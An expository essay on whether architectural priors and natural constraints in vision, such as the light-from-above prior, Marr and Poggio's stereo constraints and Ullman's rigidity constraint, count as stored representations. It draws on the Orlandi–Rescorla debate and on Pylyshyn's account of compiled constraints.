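# Whether architectural priors in vision networks count as stored representational content

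## Priors, constraints and representations in vision

Vision recovers facts about a scene from an image, but the image alone does not determine those facts. Psychologists have long demonstrated this with shaded discs, such as those in *The perception of shape from shading in a new light*, which run vertically from white at one end to black at the other. A disc with its white end at the top looks like a bump, and the same disc turned upside down looks like a hollow. The usual explanation is that people assume light comes from above, which would brighten the top of a bump and the bottom of a hollow. Artificial vision networks can show a similar preference. Some of a network's preferences come from its training and others from its design. It is an open question whether a preference that comes from a network's fixed structure, called an architectural prior, is also part of what the network represents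 about the world.

The disc can be read as a bump or a hollow, and both readings fit its brightness on the page. The brightness of a matte surface under one distant lamp depends only on the shade of the surface, the strength of the lamp and the angle at which the light strikes. If p and q are the slopes of the surface across and up the page, and (a, b, c) is the direction of the lamp, with c the component towards the viewer, the brightness of a surface of uniform shade is proportional to (c − ap − bq) / √(1 + p² + q²). Reversing both slopes turns a bump into a hollow, and moving the lamp to the opposite side reverses a and b. When both changes are made together, the minus signs cancel and every point keeps its brightness.

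This flip is one of several ambiguities. Han, Zickler and Nishino (2024) list others in *Multistable Shape from Shading Emerges from Patch Diffusion*. When lighting and surface shade are both unknown, a family of flattened and tilted shapes fits the same image, and a small, simply curved patch can be convex, concave or either of two saddles. They add that many of these ambiguities vanish once an image contains glossy highlights, cast shadows or repeated texture. Ambiguity also arises outside shading. An article in Scientific American gives the example of a nearby dwarf and a distant giant who cast images of the same size on the retina. In *Bayesian Perception Is Ecological Perception*, the philosopher Nico Orlandi borrows an example from the vision scientist David Marr, in which a sudden change of brightness may come from an edge, a change of illumination, a change of colour or a crack.

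A system that returns one shape for the disc therefore relies on something outside the image to choose it. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of a system that returns several shapes. Han and colleagues built such a network, and its samples still cluster around a few of the infinitely many shapes that would fit the image.

Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* that infinitely many general rules fit any finite set of training examples, so a learner needs some other basis for choosing a rule to apply to new cases. An inductive bias is anything other than the training data that makes a learner favour some solutions over others. Someone who has seen a bus arrive at 8:00, 8:10 and 8:20 expects the next at 8:30, although many other timetables fit those three arrivals. An architectural prior is the inductive bias that comes from a network's fixed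 structure. A learned regularity is a preference that training puts into the weights. It comes from the data, though it acts as a bias when the network processes the next image.

A Bayesian prior is a probability distribution over states of the world before the present evidence is considered. For example, a doctor expects a cold more than tuberculosis before examining a coughing patient. For the discs, suppose that light comes from above four times in five and that bumps and hollows are equally common under any light. The prior probability is then 0.4 for a bump lit from above and 0.1 for a hollow lit from below. Both would produce a disc with its white end up. The other two combinations would produce a disc with its white end down, so the image rules them out. Because the two remaining combinations are equally consistent with the image, their ratio stays at four to one, and the probability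 of a bump is 0.8.

Psychologists have measured the prior about light direction that people seem to use. *Effects of Specular Highlights on Perceived Surface Convexity* found that, on average, it peaked almost directly overhead and was broad, about 69 degrees wide at half its height. *Distinct processes of lighting priors for lightness and 3-D shape perception* (Kobayashi, Zavagno and Morikawa, 2021) found that the assumed light leaned considerably to the left when people judged shape, but came from almost straight above when they judged lightness. "Light comes from above" is thus a rough label for a prior with a direction and a spread, and the direction may differ between tasks.

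The term "constraint" is more common than "prior" in older theories. A natural constraint is a general fact about the world, such as the rigidity of most objects, that visual processing relies on to choose among interpretations. *Where is the light?* describes constraints as rules that exclude some solutions, whereas a prior distribution can make a solution merely improbable.

### What it takes to represent something

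A representation is an internal state that stands for something and can be accurate or inaccurate about it. In a car's fuel gauge, the position of the needle is called the vehicle, meaning the physical state that does the representing. The content is what the position represents, for instance that the tank is half full. The accuracy condition is what must be true for the needle to be right, in this case that the tank is half full. If the needle sticks at the halfway mark when the tank is empty, it misrepresents the fuel level.

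Many fuel gauges use a float in the tank and read correctly only when the car is roughly level. On a steep hill, the fuel runs to one end and the needle moves although no fuel has been used. The design relies on level ground, but no part of the gauge represents the ground as level. The fuel reading is wrong on the hill, but the gauge has no further state that is wrong about the slope. If the car's computer stored a figure for the usual slope and used it to correct the needle, that figure would be a further state, and a mechanic could change it and watch the needle move.

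To see a bump in a shaded picture is to be in a state that represents a shape, and that state is inaccurate if the paper is flat. Orlandi and the philosopher Michael Rescorla, who reviewed Orlandi's book *The Innocent Eye*, both accept this. They disagree about whether the preference for overhead light is itself encoded in the visual system or only wired into it. The same question arises for artificial networks, whose parts can at least be inspected.

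### From pixels to a label

A grey digital image is a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. A convolutional network passes this grid through a series of layers. In the first layer, a filter, which is a small grid of weights, slides across the image. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. For example, a three-by-three filter might have +1 along its top row, 0 along the middle and −1 along the bottom. On a disc whose brightness falls from 120 to 110 to 100 down three rows, the sum is 360 − 300 = 60. On the inverted disc it is −60, and a common next step replaces negative sums with zero. The filter's output is therefore positive across the face of the upright disc and zero across the face of the inverted one. The filter detects a direction of shading, and any link between that shading and a bump has to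 be made in later layers.

The filter uses the same weights at every position, which engineers call shared weights. A greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 50,176 numbers. Connecting every pixel to every unit of an equally large next layer would take about 2.5 billion weights, whereas one small filter has only nine. A real layer has many filters, each producing its own map of responses, and the next layer slides new filters over those maps. Later units therefore depend on larger regions of the image and on more complicated patterns. The last layer produces one score for each possible label, and the network's answer is the label with the highest score. The numbers the units produce are called activations. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, each of which lowers the error on a batch of labelled images.

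A vision transformer first cuts the image into patches, commonly 16 by 16 pixels, so that a 224 by 224 image becomes 196 patches. The network uses the same learned weights to turn each patch into a list of numbers, then adds a position embedding, a second list that marks the patch's place in the image. Without it, the network would give an image with its patches shuffled the same label as the original. In a step called attention, the network computes how strongly each patch should draw on every other patch and mixes their lists in those proportions. Attention can link opposite corners of the image from the first layer on, and its proportions depend on the image, whereas a convolutional filter applies fixed weights to near neighbours. After many rounds of mixing and further processing, a final layer scores the labels as before. Arbel and colleagues note that transformers have outperformed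 convolutional networks on some tasks with very large datasets, including image classification with 300 million images.

Neither design favours overhead light, because sliding a filter over an image and cutting the image into squares both treat its top and bottom alike. If either type of network prefers bumps lit from above, that preference must come from the values of its weights.

Researchers often study what information a network's activations carry by training a probe, a small model that predicts a chosen property of the input from those activations. For example, one could show a network thousands of discs with known light directions, record the activations at some layer, fit a simple classifier to them and test it on new discs. *I Spy With My Model's Eye* (2025) reports probes of this general kind on Llama 90B, a model that takes both images and text. The task was to find a digit "2"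 among "5"s or the reverse. The probes succeeded at earlier layers when colour alone identified the target than when the target depended on shape. A successful probe shows that the information can be extracted from the activations, but not that the network uses it.

### Four places where a bias can sit

A network's fixed wiring consists of the connections between units, the sharing of weights and the operations that run, none of which training changes. Han and colleagues' system contains a good example, although the fixed part is a step in the procedure around the network rather than a layer within it. The network infers shape from small patches, and each bump or dent in an image can be interpreted as either one. Four of them allow sixteen combinations, but people who look at the whole image and rotate it see only two, apparently because they expect one light for all four. Han and colleagues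 therefore added a step that estimates a light direction from each patch, finds the direction shared by most patches, and flips the patches that don't match. With this step, the results cluster around two interpretations of the whole surface.

Each estimated direction is a number or set of numbers that represents the direction of the light and can misrepresent it. The rule that one light dominates the scene is built into how the program uses those numbers and is not itself among them. For any bias in a network's wiring, we can likewise ask whether the network represents the regularity that its structure fits, or whether the structure only makes it behave as if the regularity held.

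A network starts training from its initial weights, which are usually small random numbers. An engineer can also copy them from a network trained on something else, or set some filters by hand to respond to edges. Initial weights influence what the network learns but do not fix it, because training can change all of them. The question is whether they already represent some regularity in images or only put the network near a solution that training would otherwise take longer to reach.

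Another experiment by Han and colleagues shows that the bias in trained weights can come from the training images. They trained two copies of their network on the same shapes, one with images lit equally often from above and below, and the other with 80% of images lit from above. They then tested both copies on an image that looks hollow if the light is overhead. In 50 samples from each, the first copy produced a fairly even mixture of bumps and hollows, and the second produced hollows more often. The experiment does not show what form this preference takes in the weights. The weights may store the content that light usually comes from above, like the stored figure for the slope, or training may only have changed how the network computes shape from shading.

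Activations last only while the network processes one image, and the contents most naturally attributed to them concern that image, such as that a surface bulges or that the light is overhead. These contents have clear accuracy conditions, and researchers can look for them with a probe. But a state that represents the light in this image as overhead need not also represent light as usually overhead. It is therefore a separate question whether any activations carry the general fact or only its consequences for the scene in view.

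Behaviour alone rarely answers these questions. *I Spy With My Model's Eye* showed three vision-language models an array of shaded circles and asked them to find the one lit from the opposite direction to the rest. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of 2024, found the target 73% of the time when it was lit from below and 55% when it was lit from above. People also do better with targets lit from below. The paper attributes this pattern to lighting regularities in the training images that have entered the models' representations of objects. That may be right, but the makeup of GPT-4o's training data is unknown, and a network with a biased response to shading would produce the same scores without storing any general fact about light.

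A model that calls a shaded disc a bump may simply have recognised a textbook figure and recalled what people say about it. *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026) tested the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 on 25 illusions, though not on shaded discs. One of the illusions was the Kanizsa figure, in which notched discs make people see a triangle that isn't drawn. When Watanabe turned the notches outward, which removes the triangle for human viewers, the models still reported one in 90 to 100% of calls. For many other illusions, the models' answers did follow the picture.

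### Innate or learned, useful or not

Discussions of the light-from-above prior often conflate whether the prior is a representation with whether it is innate. *Bayesian cognitive science, predictive brains, and the nativism debate* divides the question of innateness in two: whether experience can alter the prior, and whether people acquire it through some general-purpose mechanism or start with it as a basic piece of knowledge about light. Adams, Graf and Ernst (2004) provide direct evidence on the first question in *Experience can change the 'light-from-above' prior*, showing that active experience with a scene shifts the prior and that the shift carries over to a different task. Croydon, Karaminis and colleagues (2017), in *The light-from-above prior is intact in autistic children*, found no increase in the bias between the age of seven and adulthood. This is weak evidence for innateness,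 since a seven-year-old has already had seven years of experience with light from above.

Whether a prior was learned or built in does not settle whether it is represented. A stone stair worn hollow by feet has acquired its shape from experience, but it doesn't represent anything. The figure for the slope stored in the car's computer would be a representation even if it had been there when the car left the factory.

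Whether a prior is useful is also a separate question from whether it is represented. A preference for overhead light helps people outdoors but makes them mistake craters for mountains in some satellite photographs of Mars. Han and colleagues measured a similar trade-off with a preference for convex shapes. They trained one version of their network on mostly convex patches and another on the same patches plus flipped copies. On photographs of seven real objects, the version trained without flipped copies had the smaller error for six. Its error for a model pig, for example, was about 9 degrees, compared with 12 for the other version. But it did worse on an ambiguous image of four circles, where it strayed much further from an even split between bumps and hollows. Both results would stand whether or not any state of the network represents most objects as convex.

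## How constraints are built into early vision

It is hard to find where the brain keeps its preference for overhead light, because researchers know only part of the computation it performs. Two other natural constraints are better cases to study because mathematics shows how a system can exploit them. One applies to the shape of moving objects and the other to depth seen with two eyes. Both belong to early vision, the first stage of visual processing, which turns the retinal image into estimates of edges, depth, motion and surfaces.

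### Rigid objects in motion

In the kinetic depth effect, dots moving in certain patterns on a flat screen look like marks on a solid object turning in depth. Shimon Ullman explained the effect in 1979 with a rigidity constraint, under which people see a rigid body if a set of points moves as the points of a rigid body would. Zenon Pylyshyn's *Is vision continuous with cognition?* (1999) uses the rigidity constraint as one of its main examples of a natural constraint.

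A single picture gives the horizontal and vertical position of each dot but not its depth. More pictures do not help by themselves, because each one brings a new unknown depth for every dot. Rigidity helps because it keeps the distance between any two dots the same in every picture. Suppose the viewer is so far away that objects do not appear to shrink with distance, which makes each picture an orthographic view. For any two dots, Pythagoras's theorem then gives

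(distance in space)² = (distance in the picture)² + (difference in depth)².

If a 5 cm rod looks 4 cm long, its ends differ in depth by 3 cm. If it turns until it looks 3 cm long, the difference grows to 4 cm.

The viewer does not know the length of the rod and cannot work it out from one rod alone. Four dots give more constraints, because they form six pairs, and keeping the distance within each pair constant over three pictures gives twelve equations. The nine unknowns are the depths of three dots relative to the fourth in each picture. Counting equations does not prove that there is only one solution, but according to Pylyshyn, Ullman proved that three orthographic views of four points that do not lie in one plane determine their arrangement in space, provided that the distances between them stay fixed. One ambiguity remains, because swapping front and back leaves every squared difference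 in depth unchanged, much as the bump and the hollow shared the same shading.

Dots that move independently will almost never satisfy twelve equations in nine unknowns, so a solution is good evidence that the dots belong to one rigid object. Nearly all the visible features of an ordinary scene lie on rigid objects, so a system that adopts the rigid solution whenever one exists will usually be right, although it will be wrong about the dots on the screen.

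One program might exploit Ullman's theorem by storing a statement that objects are rigid and looking it up before deciding which equations to solve. Another might just solve the equations, and it would contain numbers for positions and depths but no number or statement that stands for rigidity. Pylyshyn thinks human vision is like the second program. He contrasts this with the view of the nineteenth-century physicist Hermann von Helmholtz that perception is an unconscious inference, in which the visual system would propose that the dots are rigidly connected and then check the proposal. Pylyshyn holds that the rigid interpretation is the only one early vision can compute from such an input, and that the system "simply does what it is wired to do".

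His evidence is that people in these experiments see depth even though they know they are looking at a flat screen. This counts against an inference that draws on everything the viewer believes, but much less against one that relies on a few assumptions of its own and has no access to the viewer's beliefs.

### A network that matches two images

In *Cooperative Computation of Stereo Disparity* (1976), the neuroscientists David Marr and Tomaso Poggio described a complete system of this kind, a network that recovers depth from a pair of images. An object's image falls at slightly different positions in the two eyes, and the size of this difference, called the disparity, depends on how far away the object is. To measure disparity, the system must first match each item in the left image with its counterpart in the right. If each eye sees four identical dots in a row, there are sixteen possible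 pairings and only four are correct.

People solve this problem even for random-dot stereograms, which are pairs of images that each look like noise alone but show shapes at different depths when each eye views one of them. Recognising an object in either image can't guide the matching, because neither image contains a recognisable object.

Marr and Poggio derived two rules for matching items between images from two physical facts: a point on a surface has only one position in space at any time, and matter forms objects whose surfaces are mostly smooth. Uniqueness allows each item in each image at most one disparity. Continuity requires disparity to vary smoothly almost everywhere, with jumps only at the edges of objects. Both rules have exceptions. *The Uniqueness Constraint Revisited* traces the uniqueness rule to the fact that surfaces are generally opaque. Marr and Poggio gave the example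 of a goldfish in a bowl, where light from the glass and light from the fish can reach the same point of the image. They therefore applied the rule to sharp changes in brightness, which usually come from only one of the two, rather than to raw pixels.

The network has one unit for every possible match, which means one for each combination of a position (x, y) and a disparity d. If the unit is on, the network has assigned disparity d to that position. Each unit inhibits its rivals, the units that would pair the same left-hand or right-hand item with a different partner. This inhibition implements uniqueness. Each unit also excites its neighbours at the same disparity, which implements continuity. At every step, the new state of a unit is

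C_new(x, y, d) = σ( S − εR + C₀(x, y, d) ).

S is the number of active supporters, meaning neighbours at the same disparity, and R is the number of active rivals. The constant ε sets how much each rival counts. C₀ is the unit's initial input, which is 1 if the two images have matching dots at the places the unit compares and 0 otherwise. In the simplest version, σ switches the unit on if the total reaches a threshold and off otherwise. Marr and Poggio set ε to 2 and the threshold to 3, and drew each unit's supporters from a disc five units across.

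A unit with an initial input of 1, five active supporters and two active rivals has a total of 5 − (2 × 2) + 1 = 2. This is below the threshold of 3, so the unit is off at the next step. If one rival turns off, the total becomes 5 − 2 + 1 = 4 and the unit is on. A rival therefore counts against a match without ruling it out at that step. A unit with no matching dots, four active supporters and no active rivals has a total of 4, so it comes on even though the images contain no match at that point. This is how the network fills in blank areas. In one example, dots covered only 5% of each image, but the network still recovered a solid square floating in front of its background, using a threshold that adjusted to the overall level of activity.

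All the units update together in repeated rounds. Given a stereogram in which dots covered half of each image, the network began in disorder and settled into the correct shape, an upside-down stepped pyramid, after fourteen rounds. Marr and Poggio argued that, with suitable settings, the stable states are the ones in which both rules hold.

Marr and Poggio called the biological relevance of their 1976 network an open question. Their later paper *A Theory of Human Stereo Vision* proposes a different five-step procedure, which starts by filtering each image at four sizes. The 1976 network is still useful here because every part of it can be inspected.

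### Where the network keeps its constraints

No unit in the network represents uniqueness, the general rule that surfaces have a single position. An active unit represents one place as having one disparity, and this representation is wrong if the surface there has another. When Marr and Poggio write of "constructing an explicit representation of the two rules", they are referring to a diagram whose lines served as the plan for the network's connections. The diagram represents the rules to its readers, but a machine built from it need not represent them, just as a bridge does not represent the equations its engineer used.

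The uniqueness rule must then lie in all the inhibitory connections together. Cutting one connection would let both members of one competing pair be on at once and leave the rest of the network unchanged. Setting ε to zero would remove the rule everywhere. In a computer simulation, ε can be a single number in memory that a programmer can change while watching the output, like the figure for the usual slope in the car's computer.

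The resemblance is incomplete because the figure for the slope is right if the road usually has that slope, but it is much harder to say what would make an ε of 2 right. Marr and Poggio found that the network converges for a fairly wide range of settings, so 2 does not seem to be an estimate of anything for which 2.5 would be wrong. The width of the disc of supporters is a better candidate, because a wide disc suits a world of broad, smooth surfaces and a narrow one suits a world of small surfaces. But the float in the fuel gauge also suits level roads without representing them.

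The network also has only seven layers of units, for disparities from −3 to +3 pixels. When Marr and Poggio gave it a pair of images with a disparity of +6, it treated them as unrelated. It behaves as if nothing in the world had a disparity greater than 3, but only because it has no units for larger disparities. No one would call this limitation a stored belief. If every restriction on a system's answers were something the system represents, missing parts would represent things too. Anyone who thinks the inhibitory connections carry content about surfaces therefore needs a reason that does not apply equally to the missing layers.

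### Why Pylyshyn calls constraints compiled

Pylyshyn says that certain natural constraints have been "compiled into the visual system", a general description that fits this network well. Compiling a program turns the programmer's instructions into a form that the machine can execute directly. The result acts in accordance with a rule that may no longer appear in it as a separate statement. A 2002 draft of his later book, *Seeing and Visualizing*, lists natural constraints under the "intrinsic architectural factors" that determine what we see, which puts them close to what engineers would call architectural priors.

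Pylyshyn mainly wanted to show that beliefs do not change what early vision computes. He calls a system cognitively penetrable if what it computes changes with a person's beliefs and goals in a way that makes sense given their content. Solving a crossword is penetrable because new information about a clue can change the answer. He argues that early vision is not penetrable. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, and they still look unequal to someone who has measured them. On his account, belief can affect visual perception only by directing attention before early vision begins and by helping to identify its output afterwards.

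A good argument for the opposing view was that vision often resolves ambiguity so sensibly that it seems to draw on knowledge. For example, when two dots flash alternately, people usually see one dot jumping back and forth. The psychologists Eric Sigman and Irvin Rock added a shape that seemed to cover each dot as it disappeared. If the shape looked opaque, people stopped seeing the jump, as if the visual system had treated the dot as hidden rather than moved. If it looked transparent, people still saw the jump. One could conclude that the visual system uses knowledge about opaque objects, and if it can use that knowledge, it is unclear why it should not use other knowledge too.

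Compiled constraints let a system reach sensible results without consulting any knowledge. The network, for example, finds the correct matches without access to stored facts about matter. This undermines the argument that vision's cleverness must come from the viewer's beliefs, so Pylyshyn can reject that argument without denying that vision is clever.

He also points out how narrow this cleverness is. The Ames window is a flat trapezium with a window painted on it, and when it rotates it appears to swing back and forth. If a rigid rod is fixed through it, observers see the rod going all the way round while the window swings, so the rod seems to pass through the frame. They see this even though they know that solid objects don't pass through each other. The constraints that do shape vision mostly concern light and geometry, as one would expect if evolution had built in a few regularities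 rather than letting early vision draw on general knowledge.

Some of Pylyshyn's critics deny that any stage of vision is closed in this way. In a commentary published with the article, the computer scientist John Tsotsos cited recordings from monkeys that had learned to attend to one of two stimuli within the region a single cell responds to. The cell's response depended on which stimulus the monkey attended to. Pylyshyn replied to such evidence that attention selects what early vision works on and does not alter the computation. Vinson (2017) later objected to a similar defence of closed perception, arguing that signals from later brain areas routinely modulate activity in the primary visual cortex. Such feedback is a difficulty for anyone who identifies early vision with a brain area, but Pylyshyn defines it by its function and allows for plenty of feedback within it.

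Slow changes in early vision raise a different difficulty. The psychologist Paul Sowden argued in another commentary that expert radiologists become more sensitive to the small, faint features that matter in mammograms, and that this change occurs in early vision itself. Pylyshyn accepts that practice can reshape early vision, and says that he and Sowden disagree only about whether to call this penetration. A person can acquire a belief from a single sentence, whereas this kind of change takes training. On this view, the shift that Adams and colleagues produced in the light-from-above prior would count as a retuning of the system rather than a new belief.

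### From "not consulted" to "not represented"

Pylyshyn says that early vision embodies its constraints "without explicitly representing and drawing inferences from" them. His arguments support the two parts of this claim unequally. He observes that people cannot report the constraints or use them outside vision, and that the constraints continue to operate even when people know they do not apply. Both observations are evidence that the constraints are isolated from the rest of the mind, but a system can store information in isolation. If the car's manufacturer sealed the computer so that the driver could neither read nor correct the figure for the slope, the computer would still store the figure, and changing it would still move the needle.

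If someone saw a bump turn into a hollow on hearing that the lamp was on the floor, it would be natural to say that the new information had replaced an assumption about where the lamp was. The failure of experiments to find this kind of penetrability is harder to interpret, because it would occur whether the assumption was stored where new information could not change it or had never existed as a separate item.

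Pylyshyn has a better argument, from simplicity. He thinks that words such as "knowledge" and "inference" are justified in a theory when they capture patterns that would otherwise be missed, such as the way a new belief changes many decisions at once. The rigidity constraint has one function in one system, and the hypothesis that the system knows about rigidity predicts nothing beyond what a description of the circuitry predicts. This is a good reason not to call the constraint knowledge, but a weaker reason to deny that it is a representation, since a fuel gauge represents the fuel level without having knowledge.

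The philosopher Athanasios Raftopoulos also holds that beliefs do not influence early vision. In *Précis of “Cognitive penetrability and the epistemic role of perception”* (Raftopoulos, 2020), he places early vision in roughly the first 120 to 140 milliseconds after an image appears and describes three ways people have understood the principles that guide it.

One reading treats the principles as causal connectors with no content. On this reading, an inhibitory connection in Marr and Poggio's network makes one unit less likely to be on when another is on, and has no meaning beyond that effect. A second reading treats the principles as tacit know-how that does not represent anything. The network can then match images correctly without any description of how to do it, as a cyclist can balance without one. A third treats them as tacit knowledge that represents something, so the whole pattern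 of connections would carry the information that a point on a surface has only one position.

Raftopoulos prefers the term "operational constraints" because "principle" suggests something with a meaning that the system could read. He says that, whichever reading is correct, the visual system neither looks up the constraints as rules nor uses them as premises. Any content they have is nonconceptual, so they do not bring the viewer's concepts into early vision.

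This is enough to defend the closure of early vision, and it also shows that "not represented" does not follow from "not consulted as a premise". Raftopoulos's category of tacit representational knowledge consists of contents that no process consults as premises. Arguing that this category is empty requires an account of what it takes for a structure to have content, which is a subject for theories of tacit knowledge.

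A reasoning system also cannot store all of its principles as premises. To infer "this is opaque" from "all surfaces are opaque" and "this is a surface", it has to take a step from the premises to the conclusion. If it stored that step as another premise, it would need a further step to apply the new premise, and so on without end. Every reasoner, including a person doing logic on paper, must therefore take some steps that are not stored as premises. So a system may be making an inference even if it has no stored premise for the principle it follows.

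Manish Singh and Donald Hoffman, two vision scientists, pressed a related point in their own commentary on Pylyshyn's article. They argued that perception fails to be inference only if inference must be deliberate and conscious, or must have free access to a person's beliefs and goals. On their broader definition, an inference is a mapping from premises to conclusions that preserves some relevant structure. Perception then qualifies, and Bayes's rule describes it:

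P(S | I) = P(I | S) P(S) / P(I).

Here S is a possible scene and I is the image. P(S | I) is the probability of the scene given the image, and P(I | S) is the probability that this scene would produce this image. P(S) is the prior probability of the scene, which Singh and Hoffman say reflects "the constraint embodied by the observer". They add that this is compatible with the closure of early vision, because the premises need not include anything the person believes.

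This kind of description fits Marr and Poggio's network without any change to its wiring. A theorist can score each complete pattern of active units by adding 1 for every pair of active supporters and every active unit with matching dots, then subtracting 2 for every pair of active rivals and 3 for every active unit. In the earlier example, switching the unit on changes the score by 5 − 4 + 1 − 3 = −1 when two rivals are active, and by +1 when only one is. The network's rule puts each unit in whichever state gives the higher score. If the theorist also assumes that the probability of a pattern, given the images, rises exponentially with its score, then that state also makes the whole pattern more probable. The terms for supporters and rivals do not depend on the images, so they belong to the prior.

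Calling the network Bayesian therefore usefully describes what it computes but adds nothing to the network itself. The same prior would also describe a machine that looked up probabilities for every pattern in a stored table. An engineer could copy that table into another device or replace it, but the first network has no such table. Singh and Hoffman's broader notion of inference covers both machines, so it does not settle which of them, if either, represents a general fact about surfaces. Orlandi and Rescorla disagree about which kind of machine the visual system is.

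Pylyshyn accepted calling early vision's computations Bayesian inferences, provided that they deal with light and space and don't use what the viewer has learned about the situation. A person who has heard that there are mice in the house may be quicker to decide that a moving blur is a mouse, but Pylyshyn placed that decision after early vision.

Singh and Hoffman also questioned whether evolved constraints have to be true. They argued that natural selection favours constraints that help an animal survive, and that the resulting priors need not converge on the actual probabilities in the world. This makes a constraint's content harder to identify, even if one grants that it has some. Theorists express Ullman's constraint as "most objects are rigid" because that wording explains why the system succeeds. A cruder statement about how dots move in an image might describe the same wiring equally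 well, but it would be true in different circumstances.

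## Are perceptual priors biases or encoded assumptions?

Orlandi holds that evolution and experience have wired the visual system to fit certain regularities in the world without giving it any representation of them. Rescorla explains the idea with an optical smoke detector, which contains a lamp and a light sensor outside the lamp's beam. When smoke drifts in, it scatters some of the light onto the sensor, and the alarm sounds. The device works because smoke scatters light, but saying that the device represents this fact would not help anyone understand it. On Orlandi's "Embedded View", the same is true of vision. People see a disc that is white at the top as a bump because light usually comes from above, but no part of the visual system has to encode that fact.

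For Orlandi, a representation can be wrong, guides action, and is partly independent of current sensory stimulation. A satellite navigation device is an example, because the driver turns where its map shows a street, whether or not the street is there. Mole and Zhao (2015), in *Vision and abstraction*, find two requirements in *The Innocent Eye* that are more exact. What a representation stands for must be absent, meaning that it reaches the sense organs only in part or not at all. It must also be distal, meaning that it belongs to the object and stays constant as viewing conditions change. The roundness of a plate is distal, but the amount of light the plate sends to one point on the retina is not.

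The percept of a bump on a flat page passes Orlandi's test for representation because no actual bump is affecting the eye. Orlandi argues that activity in the retina or primary visual cortex fails the test because it only tracks the incoming light and does not itself guide what the person does.

### Three reasons for calling priors biases

Orlandi uses "bias" for a feature that skews a system towards certain transitions without representing anything. In a brain, such a bias could be a connection that makes one group of neurons more likely to fire when another group does. This usage is narrower than "inductive bias", which leaves open whether the learner represents what it favours.

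The first reason to class priors as biases is that they do not act as premises. In older theories of unconscious inference, "light comes from above" was a premise that the visual system combined with a description of the image to infer shape. A Bayesian prior only makes a hypothesis more or less probable, and Orlandi compares it to a valve.

Rescorla replies that the hypotheses represent shapes and lighting directions, so a state that assigns probabilities to them has representational properties too. That state also affects what the person sees. A distinction Gross draws in *Probabilistic Representations in Perception* makes this reply easier to accept. Believing that there is a 70% chance of cold weather requires a thought about probability, but being 70% confident that it is cold does not. A visual system might likewise represent overhead light and give that hypothesis a large weight, without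 any premise about how probable it is. But this helps Rescorla only if the weight exists separately from the process that turns images into percepts. If the weight is just the ease with which certain images lead to certain percepts, the comparison with a valve still holds.

Orlandi's second reason is that priors do not show up outside perception, whereas encoded assumptions usually do. For example, people are unaware that they expect light to come from slightly to the left. This argument faces the same objection as a similar one by Pylyshyn, which is that a system can store information in isolation from other systems. The assumed direction of light also affects judgements of shape and lightness, so it is not confined to a single perceptual task.

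The third reason is that biases resist contrary evidence. Telling people that an implicit prejudice is unfounded does little to remove it, and telling them that two lines are equal does not remove the illusion that they differ. But the preference for overhead light gives way to some evidence. *The perception of shape from shading in a new light* reports that an external lamp changed the shape people saw in a flat shaded picture, even when the lamp's light could not reach the picture. A Bayesian would expect this, because a prior matters less when the present scene provides good evidence about its lighting. Orlandi could also accept the result, since a biased system can still respond to its surroundings, though it should not respond to argument. The third reason therefore separates priors from ordinary beliefs, but not from assumptions that the visual system stores and revises only through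 perception.

The philosopher Jakob Hohwy, commenting on Orlandi's paper, objected to the word "mere" in "mere bias". He holds that inference is matching the strength of a bias to the evidence so far and the weight of a new signal to its reliability, as a Bayesian system does. Orlandi had already answered this in the paper by arguing that a system can act as if it were reasoning without doing so. Researchers have built Bayesian models of single cells in the retinas of salamanders and rabbits, and Orlandi thinks those cells clearly represent nothing.

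### Connection weights

Orlandi extends the argument to artificial neural networks. Once a network has learned to detect faces, its connections skew it towards signalling a face when it receives a certain kind of image. Orlandi thinks we can regard the connections as biases and the units in the lower layers as mere causal intermediaries.

If this is right, training does not turn a bias into content. A learned regularity in the weights and an architectural prior would differ in origin and in how easily an engineer could change them, but neither would represent anything about the world.

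In his 2015 review, Rescorla answered that no one had yet shown how a network could explain the many phenomena that Bayesian models explain without encoding suitable priors. This answer is weaker than it looks, because a network that encodes a prior must do so in its weights or its activations, and whether weights can encode anything is what is in dispute.

Orlandi also doubted that the visual system handles symbols for real numbers, which it would apparently have to do if it stored probabilities. Rescorla, in *Bayesian Models of the Mind* (2024), agrees that no brain could list the probability of every possible range of directions, because there are infinitely many. He describes two ways neurons could encode a whole distribution implicitly.

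In the first scheme, each neuron has a preferred value, which is weighted by the neuron's number of spikes. Suppose three neurons prefer 0°, 10° and 20° and fire 2, 6 and 2 times. The mean of the encoded distribution is the weighted average of the preferred values, (0 + 60 + 40) / 10 = 10°. In one version of the scheme, the variance is inversely proportional to the total number of spikes, so if all three neurons double their firing, the mean stays at 10° and the variance halves. No neuron has to carry a symbol for "10" or for any probability.

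In the second scheme, a neuron's electrical state fluctuates, and the proportion of time it spends near each value encodes the probability of that value. Rescorla says that neither scheme is well confirmed yet. The second scheme also brings his position close to Orlandi's. A neuron that spends more of its time in states associated with overhead light has a tendency toward those states, which is a fair description of a bias. Anyone who calls it an encoded prior has to explain what makes the proportion of time correct or incorrect, beyond its usefulness.

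Gładziejewski, in *Predictive processing, implicit and explicit*, thinks that brains contain both kinds of mechanism. Some processing is merely attuned to the statistics of natural scenes and "predicts" regularities only in a loose sense. Other mechanisms use a model with separate parts, each of which stands for a hidden cause of the sensory signal, much as marks on a map stand for places. He adds that the rules for updating even this kind of model can remain implicit. This compromise is plausible, but it leaves open which kind of mechanism produces a given preference, such as the one for overhead light.

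### Coloured discs with missing partners

Mole and Zhao present an experiment that they say refutes Orlandi by Orlandi's own standards. Each of 56 participants watched 400 arrays of coloured discs for one second per array. They pressed a button whenever two neighbouring discs had the same colour, a task meant only to keep them attentive. For half the participants, the colours followed a rule the experimenters did not mention. A red disc always had a blue one immediately to its right, a green disc always sat directly above a pink one, and two further pairs lay along diagonals. For the other half, a red disc always had a neighbour on its right, but the neighbour's colour varied.

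After a rest of about two minutes, a single disc flashed on the screen for a tenth of a second. Three seconds later, the participants pointed to where it had been. Those who had seen the fixed pairs placed a red disc slightly further to the right than the others did, towards where its blue partner would have been. The shift appeared for every pair of colours. The participants showed no awareness of the rule.

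The stored information seems to meet both of Orlandi's requirements. No blue disc was on the screen when the participants responded, so the information concerns something absent. The rule also held wherever a pair appeared in the grid, so the information is not about the light on any one part of the retina. Mole and Zhao conclude that whatever stores this information is a representation.

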